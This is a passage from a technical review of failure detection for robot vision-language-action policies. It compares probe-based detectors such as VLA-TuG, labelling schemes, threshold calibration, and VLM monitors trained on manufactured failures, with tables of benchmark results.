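The 218 tasks come from LIBERO-X, a benchmark that tests VLAs on progressively larger changes to their tasks and scenes. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, made 2,180 attempts, an average of ten per task, and failed 1,258 of them (58 per cent).

Each task has a skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, and a signature, which combines the skill with the kind of object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the length of the task. For example, if the robot has to place a bowl to the left of a bowl drainer, the object is a bowl, the relation is "left of" and the landmark is the drainer.

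| Split | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 175 | 43 | The task itself, though its skill and signature may occur in training |
| New signature | 162 | 56 | The combination of familiar parts |
| New skill | 159–209 | 9–59 | The whole skill |

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the new-skill test eight times, leaving out a different one of the eight skills each time. In the other two splits, the unseen tasks are the same in all three training runs, so the variation between runs doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. However, 43 or 56 unseen tasks are a much better sample than three.

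VLA-TuG also includes two smaller tests. In the first, π0.5 and GR00T each made 500 attempts at LIBERO-10, with seven tasks seen and three unseen. Both policies rarely fail on the original tasks, so the main camera's view was partly blocked in half of the attempts. The second test used a physical Kinova Gen3 arm running GR00T on eight tasks, and 254 of the 399 rollouts failed. The detector was trained on seven tasks and tested on the eighth. The tasks include flipping a basket upright, closing a drawer and stacking a block, so leaving out one task often leaves out a skill.

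### Training on what comes before the mistake

On LIBERO-X, GR00T plans eight actions at a time, which the robot carries out in 0.4 seconds. For each plan, VLA-TuG takes features from a middle layer of the VLA. It averages them separately over the main camera image, the wrist camera image and the instruction, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers, which it feeds to an LSTM.

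Three small networks, called heads, then take the LSTM's output as input. One outputs a failure score between 0 and 1, and another predicts the type of failure. The third is used only in training, where it learns to match the LSTM's output to a short description of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". The whole probe trains in about seven seconds and adds 0.12 ms per step.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways of labelling a failed rollout. Suppose the rollout has 20 steps and the failure begins at step 12. Two of the methods use a window of 2.4 seconds, or six steps, before step 12.

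| Labelling | Steps labelled success | Steps labelled failure | Steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | – | 1–12 | 13–20 |
| Onset | 1–5 | 6–12 | 13–20 |
| Post-onset | 1–5 | 6–20 | – |
| Trajectory (SAFE) | – | 1–20 | – |

In all four methods, every step of a successful rollout counts as success.

VLA-TuG uses pre-onset labelling so that the probe does not learn to recognise rollouts that have already failed. It leaves out the steps after onset because labelling them as successes would give the probe contradictory examples.

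Good steps before the mistake still count as failure, a problem that Hide-and-Seek addresses. However, Podolinsky and colleagues intend the score to predict how the rollout will end.

If the gripper closes on air and the arm carries on to the plate with nothing in it, the onset of the failure is normally the missed grasp. VLA-TuG may predict that missed grasp, but its training includes no steps after the onset, so it has no examples of the state hallucination that follows, in which the robot acts as if it held the object. Zhu and colleagues saw this behaviour in OpenVLA, which sometimes issued lifting or carrying commands although the object was not secured.

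### One cent per failed episode

Pre-onset labelling needs an onset for every failed rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts video, to label the 3,180 simulated rollouts and the physical ones in three passes. In the first pass, the model was given the video of each failed rollout and output the type of failure and an approximate time. In the second, it was given a slowed clip around that time and selected a single frame. In the third, it generated a phrase of two to six words for every three seconds of the video.

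The labels cost about one cent per failed episode and less than $50 in total. This avoids most of the expense of marking onsets by hand, as Ma and colleagues did for 1,500 rollouts.

However, Podolinsky and colleagues report no comparison between Gemini's labels and human ones. Park and colleagues at least had researchers review some of the times GPT-5.2 marked as the start of a failure. In *WorldGuide* (2026), a vision-language model also marks when failures begin, and people checked a random sample of the videos.

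The VLA-TuG study checks Gemini's onset labels only indirectly, by moving every onset one or two seconds later and scoring the same alarms again. All the detectors improve, because more of their alarms now come before the onset. On LIBERO-X, a two-second delay raises scores on unseen tasks by 2.1 to 2.4 points for VLA-TuG and 3.5 to 4.0 for SAFE-LSTM, but VLA-TuG's rank doesn't change. A uniform delay therefore wouldn't overturn the main results, though the test doesn't show how many individual onsets are wrong or what happens if Gemini tends to mark failures too late.

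The types of failure are probably less reliable than the times, because Gemini had to choose among ten types. For *RoboGaze* (2026), trained annotators labelled failures in computer-generated videos of robots. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the exact type of a failure than on its broad category.

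### Counting only the alarms that come in time

AUROC gives a detector full credit for an alarm that sounds long after the bowl has hit the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues instead count a failure as caught only if the alarm sounds at or before the onset. They plot the share of failures caught in this way, $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$, against the false-positive rate $x$, and take the average height of the curve up to a false-positive rate of 40 per cent:

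$$A=\frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4}\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(x)\,dx.$$

They stop at 40 per cent because a detector that interrupts more than two in five successful rollouts is of little practical use.

A score of 100 means the detector catches every failure in time with no false alarms. For a detector that guesses, the share of failures caught in time would at best equal the share of successes interrupted. Its curve would then be the diagonal $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}=x$, which has an average height of 20 per cent between 0 and 40. Guessing therefore scores about 20 on this measure, compared with 50 on AUROC, or less if some alarms come after the onset.

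### Results on seen and unseen tasks

The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE-LSTM and with a simpler method based on Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis method fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of successful training steps and another to those of failed ones. It scores a new step by how much closer it is to the failure Gaussian than to the success Gaussian, adjusting each distance for that Gaussian's spread in each direction.

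| Test | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 69.6 | 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new signature | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 64.4 | 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 | 85.7 | 40.2 |
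| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.7 | 29.2 |
| Physical robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

The detectors' ranking on seen tasks is a poor guide to how they perform on new skills. Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three on seen tasks, so a developer who tested only on those would choose it, but it does worse than guessing on unseen tasks that need new skills. The method measures distance to two clouds of training features, and the features of a new skill probably lie far from both.

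VLA-TuG's best-supported result is its 8.9-point lead over SAFE-LSTM on new skills, because it comes from eight different sets of unseen tasks. The standard deviation across skills is 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM. If the skills were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, so the lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

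Elsewhere, VLA-TuG's lead is small, absent or uncertain. On new tasks, both versions of SAFE are slightly ahead of it, with SAFE-MLP at 42.3. On new signatures, SAFE-MLP scores 46.2, less than a point behind VLA-TuG. SAFE-LSTM is ahead of VLA-TuG on LIBERO-10 with GR00T. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, VLA-TuG leads SAFE-LSTM by 13 points, but VLA-TuG's standard deviation there is 20.9 points.

Neither detector is much better than guessing on a new physical task. VLA-TuG leads SAFE-LSTM by 0.7 points on the physical robot, but moving the onsets one second later puts SAFE-LSTM ahead.

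All three detectors in the table score much lower even on the mildest split, new tasks. VLA-TuG drops from 67.9 to 40.2, about as much as it does on new skills. This may be because it learns which seen tasks tend to fail. In 37 per cent of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object, on average less than six seconds into the rollout. Whether GR00T confuses two objects may depend mostly on the scene and the instruction. If so, a detector trained on other attempts at the same task could predict the outcome from the start, but what it had learned would help little on a different task. Comparing failures and successes within each task would test this explanation.

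VLA-TuG does better on new signatures than on new tasks, even though the new signatures are supposed to be further from training. Scores therefore do not fall steadily with distance. The splits contain different unseen tasks, and failures are easier to predict on some tasks than on others, so the ranking of the detectors is more informative than the change in any one detector's score between splits.

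The size of the drop in performance also depends on the measure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, tested SAFE-MLP with π0.5 on six VLABench tasks, training on three and testing on the other three in all 20 possible splits. Its AUROC was 0.896 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.930 when it was trained on all six. When they scored individual steps against failure onsets marked by hand, the corresponding figures were 0.866 and 0.894. In the VLA-TuG study, SAFE-MLP falls from 56.8 to 23.5 on new skills. The two studies use different tasks and policies, but they also score detectors differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues give credit for recognising a failure after it has happened, which may well be easier on an unfamiliar task than predicting it.

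### How much the labels matter

Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with each of the four labelling methods. The table gives the scores on unseen LIBERO-X tasks.

| Labelling | New task | New signature | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Onset | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Trajectory | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Post-onset | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

On new tasks, three of the four methods score nearly the same. On new skills, leaving out the steps after the onset of failure raises the score from 21.6, which is close to chance, to 39.0. This supports the idea that what happens after a failure is specific to the skill, while the signs before it are more general.

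However, part of the gap comes from the measure, which ignores alarms after the onset of failure. Post-onset labelling trains the network to output low scores early in a failed rollout and high scores after the onset. The result shows that pre-onset labels are better for forecasting failure, but they may not be better for every detector. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, trajectory labels scored higher on unseen tasks, at 52.0 against 47.9, though the difference is well within the variation between splits.

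SAFE-LSTM also uses trajectory labels and scores 30.1 on new skills, 8.5 points more than VLA-TuG's network with the same labels. VLA-TuG's design therefore has no advantage on new skills apart from its labels. Its two extra heads don't explain its lead either, because removing both raised the score on new skills to 43.6. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test Hide-and-Seek, which would have shown whether inferring the onset works as well as labelling it.

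Detectors that use the robot's planned actions did badly. ActProbe scored 13.6 on new skills and only 20.3 on the corresponding seen tasks, so poor generalisation is not its main problem here. Yet when Zhu and colleagues tested ActProbe with OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO-Spatial tasks, its AUROC after 60 actions was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for SAFE-LSTM. The two studies use different policies and measures. The kinds of failure may also matter, because a detector of erratic movement would miss an arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong object.

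On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, moving the onsets two seconds later raises the score on unseen tasks from 36.4 to 53.2 for STAC, which measures disagreement between successive plans, but only from 47.9 to 55.4 for VLA-TuG. Many of STAC's alarms evidently come just after the mistake.

### Predicting the type of failure

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what help the robot needs. VLA-TuG's second head classifies the problem as one of ten types, including a failed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination and a robot that is stuck. Hallucination is not one of the types, so a gripper that closes on air counts as a failed grasp whether the robot tries again or carries on as if it held the object.

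Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest types, which left seven for LIBERO-X and five for the physical robot. They then measured how often the prediction was right at the moment of the alarm, giving each type equal weight.

| Test | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) | Random guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new task | 34.2 | 25.5 | 14.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new signature | 35.6 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
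| LIBERO-X, new skill | 33.6 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Physical robot | 54.3 | 21.7 | 20.0 |

The predictions are better than chance in simulation, but they are wrong about four times in five on new skills. On a new physical task, they are barely better than chance.

When the head names three types, the correct one is among them in 56 to 60 per cent of cases on unseen LIBERO-X tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 44 per cent over a baseline that always names the three most common types. On new skills, that baseline scores 39.0 per cent, below the 42.9 per cent expected from random guessing, and the head's improvement over guessing is 31 per cent.

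Early alarms make the type harder to predict. If the head predicts at the true onset instead of at the alarm, accuracy on new skills rises from 20.3 to 30.0 per cent. Before the onset, a grasp that is about to fail may be hard to distinguish from an object that is about to topple.

Podolinsky and colleagues also demonstrated how the predictions could guide a correction. After an alarm, the robot paused. For a predicted grasp failure, for example, it then moved its gripper sideways before the policy resumed. They showed individual successes but did not measure how often such corrections help.

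### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

An ordinary conformal threshold limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that failures will be detected. VLA-TuG's threshold is meant to raise an alarm in at most a share $\alpha$ of successful rollouts, and at or before the onset of failure in at least a share $\beta$ of failed ones. Podolinsky and colleagues choose it with Learn-then-Test, a general procedure for finding settings that meet several error limits at once. This requires past successes and past failures with marked onsets.

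The procedure tries 181 candidate thresholds and accepts one only if the results on past cases would be very unlikely had the threshold missed either target. Suppose $\alpha$ is 20 per cent and there are 80 successful rollouts. If a threshold's true false-positive rate were 20 per cent, about 16 of these rollouts would set off the alarm. The chance of six or fewer doing so would be 0.0018, and the chance of seven or fewer would be 0.0053. The procedure requires a chance of at most 0.0025, so a threshold passes this test only if it raises at most six false alarms. The conformal rule would have allowed 15. A similar test applies to the failures, and a threshold has to pass both.

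With at least 90 per cent probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new rollouts from the same source. If no threshold passes, the procedure abstains, and the operator knows that either the detector can't meet those targets or there are too few rollouts to show that it can.

Podolinsky and colleagues applied it to 14 LIBERO-X runs, three on new tasks, three on new signatures and eight on new skills. With a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent, it abstained in all 14 runs. With limits from 15 to 50 per cent, it abstained in four to seven. These counts depend partly on how the researchers set the second target, $\beta$. For each limit, they chose the highest $\beta$ that at least half of the runs could support, which was 35 per cent of failures for a limit of 20 per cent.

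Every certified run met both the false-alarm limit and the target for early catches on held-out rollouts of seen tasks. The guarantee does not apply to unseen tasks, where 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs stayed within the false-alarm limit and 57 to 90 per cent met the target for early catches. With the same limits, a constant conformal threshold stayed within its limit on unseen tasks in at most 21 per cent of runs, and a time-varying one in at most 29 per cent.

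Most of that advantage seems to come from caution. The table gives average rates in per cent.

| Threshold and limit | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early catches, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 37.0 |
| Constant conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 19.2 | 37.2 | 61.8 |
| Time-varying conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 47.0 |
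| Constant conformal, 10% | 14 of 14 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 35.3 |

The joint threshold's false-positive rate also rises by about half on unseen tasks, but it starts low enough that it usually stays under the limit. Setting the constant conformal threshold to target a 10 per cent false-positive rate, in order to keep the actual rate below 20 per cent, would have given almost the same rates of false alarms and early detections on unseen tasks. The two methods' averages also cover different runs, because the joint procedure abstained in half of them. The joint procedure's distinctive benefits are that it sets a target for catching failures and can abstain, but it does not correct for distribution shift.

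### Moving a threshold to other tasks

Other detectors show the same weakness. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (October 2026), Li, Tan and colleagues measured how much a VLA's planned actions change when its instruction is reworded. This score needs no training on failures, but it does need a threshold. They set one on successful rollouts from the LIBERO-Object suite so that 10 per cent of planning steps would exceed it. On LIBERO-Spatial, 39 per cent did, and the robot would have called for help in half of all episodes. The median score on LIBERO-Spatial was about twice as high, so the threshold set on LIBERO-Object was far too low.

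Calibrating on the same suite helped, but 15.6 per cent of steps still exceeded the threshold. That share rose to 33.3 per cent when a high score made the robot replan sooner. The robot then made more of its plans in situations that produce high scores, which the calibration rollouts had sampled less often. A detector that pauses or redirects the robot could have the same problem, since its interventions change the situations it is used in.

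A false-positive rate can also look low because it is measured at only one moment. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, 12.5 per cent of the successful rollouts were above a fixed threshold at step 60, but 50.7 per cent had crossed it at least once by then and would have been interrupted if every alarm stopped the robot. The rates for VLA-TuG count an alarm at any point in the rollout.

It is unclear whether the threshold should vary over time. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold because disturbances can slow the robot down, so step 50 of a new rollout may not match step 50 of earlier ones. But Hide-and-Seek did much better on unseen tasks with a varying threshold when the policy was π0.

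*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) recommends recalibrating in the new conditions during long deployments, in which hardware wears out and sensors drift. But recalibrating only changes the detector's threshold, so it cannot improve how the detector ranks rollouts. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added disturbed rollouts only to SAFE's calibration data, its F1 score on the physical robot rose from 0.41 to 0.45 with π0 and stayed at 0.75 with π0-FAST. Adding such rollouts only to the training data raised the scores to 0.58 and 0.81, respectively. They note that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

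### How many alarms are real

Even if the error rates hold, an alarm means less when failures are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that fail. If the detector meets both of its targets, the chance that a rollout with an alarm really fails is at least

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})\ge\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If a robot fails in 20 per cent of 1,000 rollouts, a detector operating at the targets certified above, $\alpha=0.20$ and $\beta=0.35$, catches 70 of the 200 failures in time and interrupts 160 of the 800 successes. Only 70 of the 230 alarms, or 30 per cent, are real. If the robot fails in 5 per cent of the rollouts, the detector raises an average of 17.5 real alarms and 190 false ones, so only 8 per cent are real.

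These are worst cases, because the detector beat its targets on seen tasks, with 10.4 per cent false alarms and 58.1 per cent early catches. The last column uses those rates.

| Rollouts that fail (%) | Real alarms, minimum (%) | Real alarms at measured rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (LIBERO-X) | 71 | 89 |
| 20 | 30 | 58 |
| 5 | 8 | 23 |

The high figures for LIBERO-X are therefore due in large part to the robot failing more often than it succeeds. As policies improve, a growing share of the same detector's alarms will be false, and the remaining failures may also be of kinds it catches less often.

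If a robot fails 5 per cent of the time and a detector catches 35 per cent of those failures early, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be below about 1.8 per cent for at least half of its alarms to be real. The joint procedure would need more than 320 successful rollouts with no false alarms to certify this limit, but the LIBERO-X calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes. They also contained 92 to 120 failures, and collecting 100 failures takes about 2,000 rollouts at a failure rate of 5 per cent.

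## Vision-language models trained on manufactured failures

The probes described so far depend on recordings of the robot's own failures, which are scarce and can be expensive and sometimes unsafe to collect. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found only 838 failures among 12,625 eligible recordings from RH20T, a large collection of human-operated robot movements.

Many researchers therefore introduce faults into successful demonstrations. They know which fault they introduced, so nobody has to label it afterwards. They then use the altered demonstrations to further train, or fine-tune, a VLM that has already learned from large collections of images and text. The resulting detector is an external monitor that judges camera images. The labels below record whether something failed and often how, but none of these datasets labels hallucination as such.

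### Spoiling the movement

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early large dataset of this kind. Its program, FailGen, works in RLBench, a simulator that stores each demonstration as a series of keyframes, the main poses the arm passes through. FailGen alters the keyframes, plays the demonstration and uses the simulator's success check to find which changes make the task fail. The gripper may stay open, lose its grip partway through, arrive in the wrong place or at the wrong angle, skip a rotation, act in the wrong order, or target the wrong object. This produced 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks.

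A scripted arm doesn't react to its mistakes. If the grip loosens, it still moves to the destination and opens the gripper there. Many of these recordings therefore probably contain what Lee and colleagues call state hallucination, but they are labelled only with the original fault, such as a slip.

The AHA detector is a VLM with 13 billion parameters. Its input is one image, with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe so far. It outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the current sub-task succeeded, and a short explanation if the answer is "no". The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

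| Test | AHA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unseen RLBench tasks | 70.2 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 8.0 |
| ManiSkill, a different simulator | 100.0 | 68.8 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| RoboFail, a physical UR5 arm | 64.3 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 0.0 |

LLaVA, the model Duan and colleagues started from, scored near zero. Random answers to a balanced test would score 50, so these scores suggest that the tests consist mostly of failures, which LLaVA either mistook for successes or answered in the wrong format. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes the RLBench data as failures only. A detector that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on such a test, so high scores are little evidence of how well a detector avoids false alarms. The perfect score on ManiSkill also comes from only 130 examples, into which FailGen had introduced the same kinds of failure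 as in the training data.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) introduces errors into both movements and plans. Its simulated training data contain 12,358 executions of single sub-tasks and 5,808 written plans, about half of them correct. In the failed executions, the gripper stays open, misses the object, handles the wrong object, or leaves the right one in the wrong place or state. The mistakes in the plans are invented, as they are in VEGAS's training data. A language model swaps an object or a destination, and simple rules delete, reorder or insert steps.

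Guardian is a fine-tuned version of InternVL3-8B, an open VLM. To check an execution, it takes separate pictures from before and after the sub-task, from one or more cameras, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A larger VLM, given the cause of each failure in its prompt, wrote the reasoning for the training examples. Training with this reasoning raised average accuracy from 80 to 83 per cent on executions and from 78 to 84 per cent on plans. But writing out the reasoning lengthens each check from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds, which is even slower than the untrained VLM monitor that Park and colleagues tried. Guardian is therefore better suited to checking between sub-tasks than while the arm is moving.

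### Changing the instruction instead

Unlike a simulated demonstration, a recording of a physical robot cannot be replayed with a fault added. For real images, Pacaud and colleagues used BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations on a WidowX arm, which gave them another 7,830 executions and 4,880 plans. They turned successful executions into failures by either changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the movement, or replacing the final image with the first to represent a robot that had made no progress.

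Replacing the picture leaves an obvious trace, because it produces two identical images. Two real photographs are almost never identical, since a stuck robot may still shake and the light may change. Guardian catches 96 per cent of no-progress failures, its best result for any kind of execution failure, but part of that score may come from checking whether the two pictures are the same. It catches only 61 per cent of failures in which the right object ends up in the wrong place or state.

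Grislain and colleagues made all their training failures by changing the instruction. They started with about 150 demonstrations of each of 34 tasks in the CALVIN simulator. Half of their examples keep the original instruction, and the other half replace it with a different instruction from the same category. In one failure example, the robot turns a pink block to the right when the instruction is to turn it left. Because CALVIN always contains the same set of objects, the label marks a mismatch between instruction and behaviour rather than a missing object.

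I-FailSense starts from PaliGemma2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and trains it in two stages. Grislain and colleagues first fine-tuned the VLM to answer "success" or "fail". They then froze it and trained three small classifier blocks on layers at different depths. These blocks are probes, but on the VLM that watches the robot and not on the VLA that moves it. The VLM's own answer counts twice in the final vote, so the verdict is success if

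$$y_1+y_2+y_3+2y_{\text{VLM}}>2.5,$$

where each $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The VLM's answer stands unless all three blocks disagree with it.

With one camera, I-FailSense correctly classified 90.6 per cent of new CALVIN examples. Without the blocks it scored 85.7 per cent, and PaliGemma2 without any fine-tuning scored 47.3 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is more than twice the size and was also not fine-tuned, scored 68.0 per cent. The test examples come from the same simulator and contain the same kind of error as the training data, so the 90.6 per cent measures performance on seen tasks.

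### From simulation to real images

Grislain and colleagues tested I-FailSense on 400 failures they made in RLBench, following AHA's method because the original data were not public. I-FailSense flagged 89 per cent of them, although it had never trained on RLBench or on slips and missed grasps. The published figure for AHA, which had trained on such failures, is 70 per cent, but the two detectors were tested on different data. The I-FailSense test also contained no successes, so the detector's false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown.

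Grislain and colleagues also tested the detector on 276 recordings from DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations, after pairing half of them with the wrong instruction. The published rates imply that the two-camera version, trained only in simulation, called 92 per cent of the mismatched recordings failures, but also 68 per cent of the correct ones. Its accuracy was 62 per cent. It therefore tended to answer "fail" on unfamiliar images regardless of what they showed, and the same tendency may have raised its score on AHA's failures.

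Accuracy on DROID rose to 74 per cent when Grislain and colleagues retrained the three blocks on real images. They call this minimal further training, but it took 6,000 labelled examples, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75 per cent on the same test without further training. DROID's recordings also come from many different scenes, so some of the wrong instructions may name an object that isn't in the picture, and a model could get those right just by noticing that the object is missing.

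Retraining the blocks on simulated and real examples together gave an accuracy of only 68 per cent, but Pacaud and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows Guardian's percentage accuracy, averaged over plans and executions for tests that include both.

| Training data | RLBench (simulated) | BridgeData V2 (real) | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 69 | 65 | 73 | 75 |
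| Simulated only | 82 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 66 |
| Real only | 65 | 86 | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Both | 85 | 88 | 78 | 83 | 85 |

The last three tests are real and contributed nothing to the training data. Guardian averages 71 per cent on them without fine-tuning, 69 with simulated data, 72 with real data and 82 with both. Fine-tuning on either source alone made Guardian much better at recognising failures from that source but hardly changed its performance elsewhere.

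The combined dataset is also larger, and Pacaud and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data. But size probably isn't the whole explanation, because 18,000 simulated examples alone brought no average gain. A VLM trained on one source can rely on incidental cues that reveal failures in that source, and adding a second source with different images and faults makes those cues less useful. I-FailSense may have gained nothing from mixing because only its small blocks trained on real images, while the rest of the VLM had trained only on simulated ones.

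Simulated data worked better for Rajaprakash and colleagues, but their detector was a probe trained on failures from the VLA's own attempts. A probe needs the VLA's features to transfer, not the appearance of the images.

### Unseen objects and an unseen arm

In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) manufactured corrections along with failures. Their program shifts, rotates or freezes a simulated arm at one stage of a demonstration. If the task then fails, the program searches for a movement that leads from the faulty path back to the correct one, replays the attempt with that movement added, and keeps the correction if the task succeeds. They produced 131,000 failures with corrections from three cube tasks (picking up, pushing and stacking), and added about 56,000 examples without failures.

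They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM on these data. Every ten steps, the VLM checks the recent camera images. If it detects a failure, it moves the arm itself and then returns control to the VLA. The training data contained only cubes and a Franka arm. The table gives the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, with other objects and with another arm, the xArm 6.

| What is new | Task | VLA alone (%) | With FailSafe (%) |
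|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Pick up a sphere | 44 | 68 |
| Object | Place a sphere | 36 | 52 |
| Object | Pick up a charger | 80 | 92 |
| Arm | Pick up a cube | 100 | 100 |
| Arm | Push a cube | 100 | 100 |
| Arm | Stack cubes | 56 | 76 |

The average gain is 17.4 points with the new objects and 6.7 points with the new arm, an xArm. All of the gain on the xArm comes from stacking, because the VLA never failed at the other two tasks. It seems to have attempted each task 25 times, so the gain in stacking is five more successful attempts.

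These figures measure task success after correction, not detection accuracy. Task success doesn't improve after a correct alarm if the correction is poor, or fall after a false alarm if the arm moves only slightly and the VLA carries on. Some corrections may also help for reasons unrelated to detection. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the arm was almost frozen until FailSafe nudged it. A random nudge might sometimes work too, but they report no comparison with random nudges.

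FailSafe measured detection accuracy only on the three training tasks, with the cubes in new positions. Its model was right in 91 per cent of 1,712 examples. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no failure" every time and scored 24 per cent, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 76 per cent, more than GPT-4o's 70. FailSafe's model clearly beats that baseline, but the paper gives no detection score for the spheres, the charger or the xArm.

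Guardian had a similar result on a physical UR5 arm, which was not in its training data. Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to check a robot policy called 3D-LOTUS++ after each step, with up to three retries. In some attempts, a person disturbed the scene by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one.

| Verifier | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
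| Untrained InternVL3-8B | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained VLM helped when people interfered but made results worse when they didn't. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to tell success from failure. Guardian improved results in both cases, though the figures again combine the quality of its verdicts with the benefit of retrying.

### Failures in long household tasks

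A tabletop detector judges one grasp or one placement at a time. In a longer task, such as putting the groceries away, the agent moves between rooms, and a mistake may have happened several actions earlier. *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on such tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. A program inserts one of three events into a script: the agent drops an object, fails to grab it, or looks for it in the wrong place. The benchmark has 3,323 episodes from 65 tasks.

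Each VLM received the task, the list of actions so far and four images of the latest event, and had to determine whether anything unexpected had happened. Half of the test examples contained a failure.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.3 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 22.0 |
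| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the untrained models usually answered that nothing had gone wrong. The newest of them, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, is no longer Google's latest, so the best current models may do better. Some of the missed failures are also debatable. The labels count walking into the wrong room as a failure, but a sensible agent will sometimes do that when it doesn't know where something is.

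Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from FAER raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failure detection from chance level to the best of the models compared. The same program generated the training and test failures. One of the three homes appears only in the test, but Song and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. Fine-tuning did not improve the model's ability to choose the next action. RoboFAC, a detector trained on tabletop failures, produced the same repetitive text for every example and detected no failures.

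A VLM can also hallucinate while checking for failures. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a recording in which a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl stays empty, but Gemma 4 31B judged the attempt a success, and its reasoning described an apple clearly visible inside the bowl. Fine-tuned detectors make similar mistakes. Pacaud and colleagues had an annotator review 300 of Guardian's written explanations. Depending on the test, 68 to 93 per cent of Guardian's wrong verdicts began with an inaccurate description of the pictures.

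### Do manufactured failures resemble natural ones?

Duan and colleagues chose AHA's seven faults after reviewing existing robot datasets and watching policies fail. This makes the faults plausible, but the detector's accuracy on real failures was only 64 per cent. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations stay close to the faults in its training data, and suggest also collecting failures from trained policies.

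Pacaud and colleagues compared manufactured and natural failures more directly. They ran the 3D-LOTUS++ policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each by hand, and found that the mix of failure types was similar to that in their dataset of manufactured failures. This supports their choice of categories for one policy in one simulator, but it doesn't show that a manufactured missed grasp looks like a natural one.

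UR5-Fail is a better test of this, because its execution failures occurred naturally while 3D-LOTUS++ was controlling a physical arm. Guardian and GPT-4o were both 77 per cent accurate on those executions. Guardian did better only on UR5-Fail's plans, with 89 per cent against 85, and the failures in those plans were manufactured by the same program that corrupted the plans in Guardian's training data.

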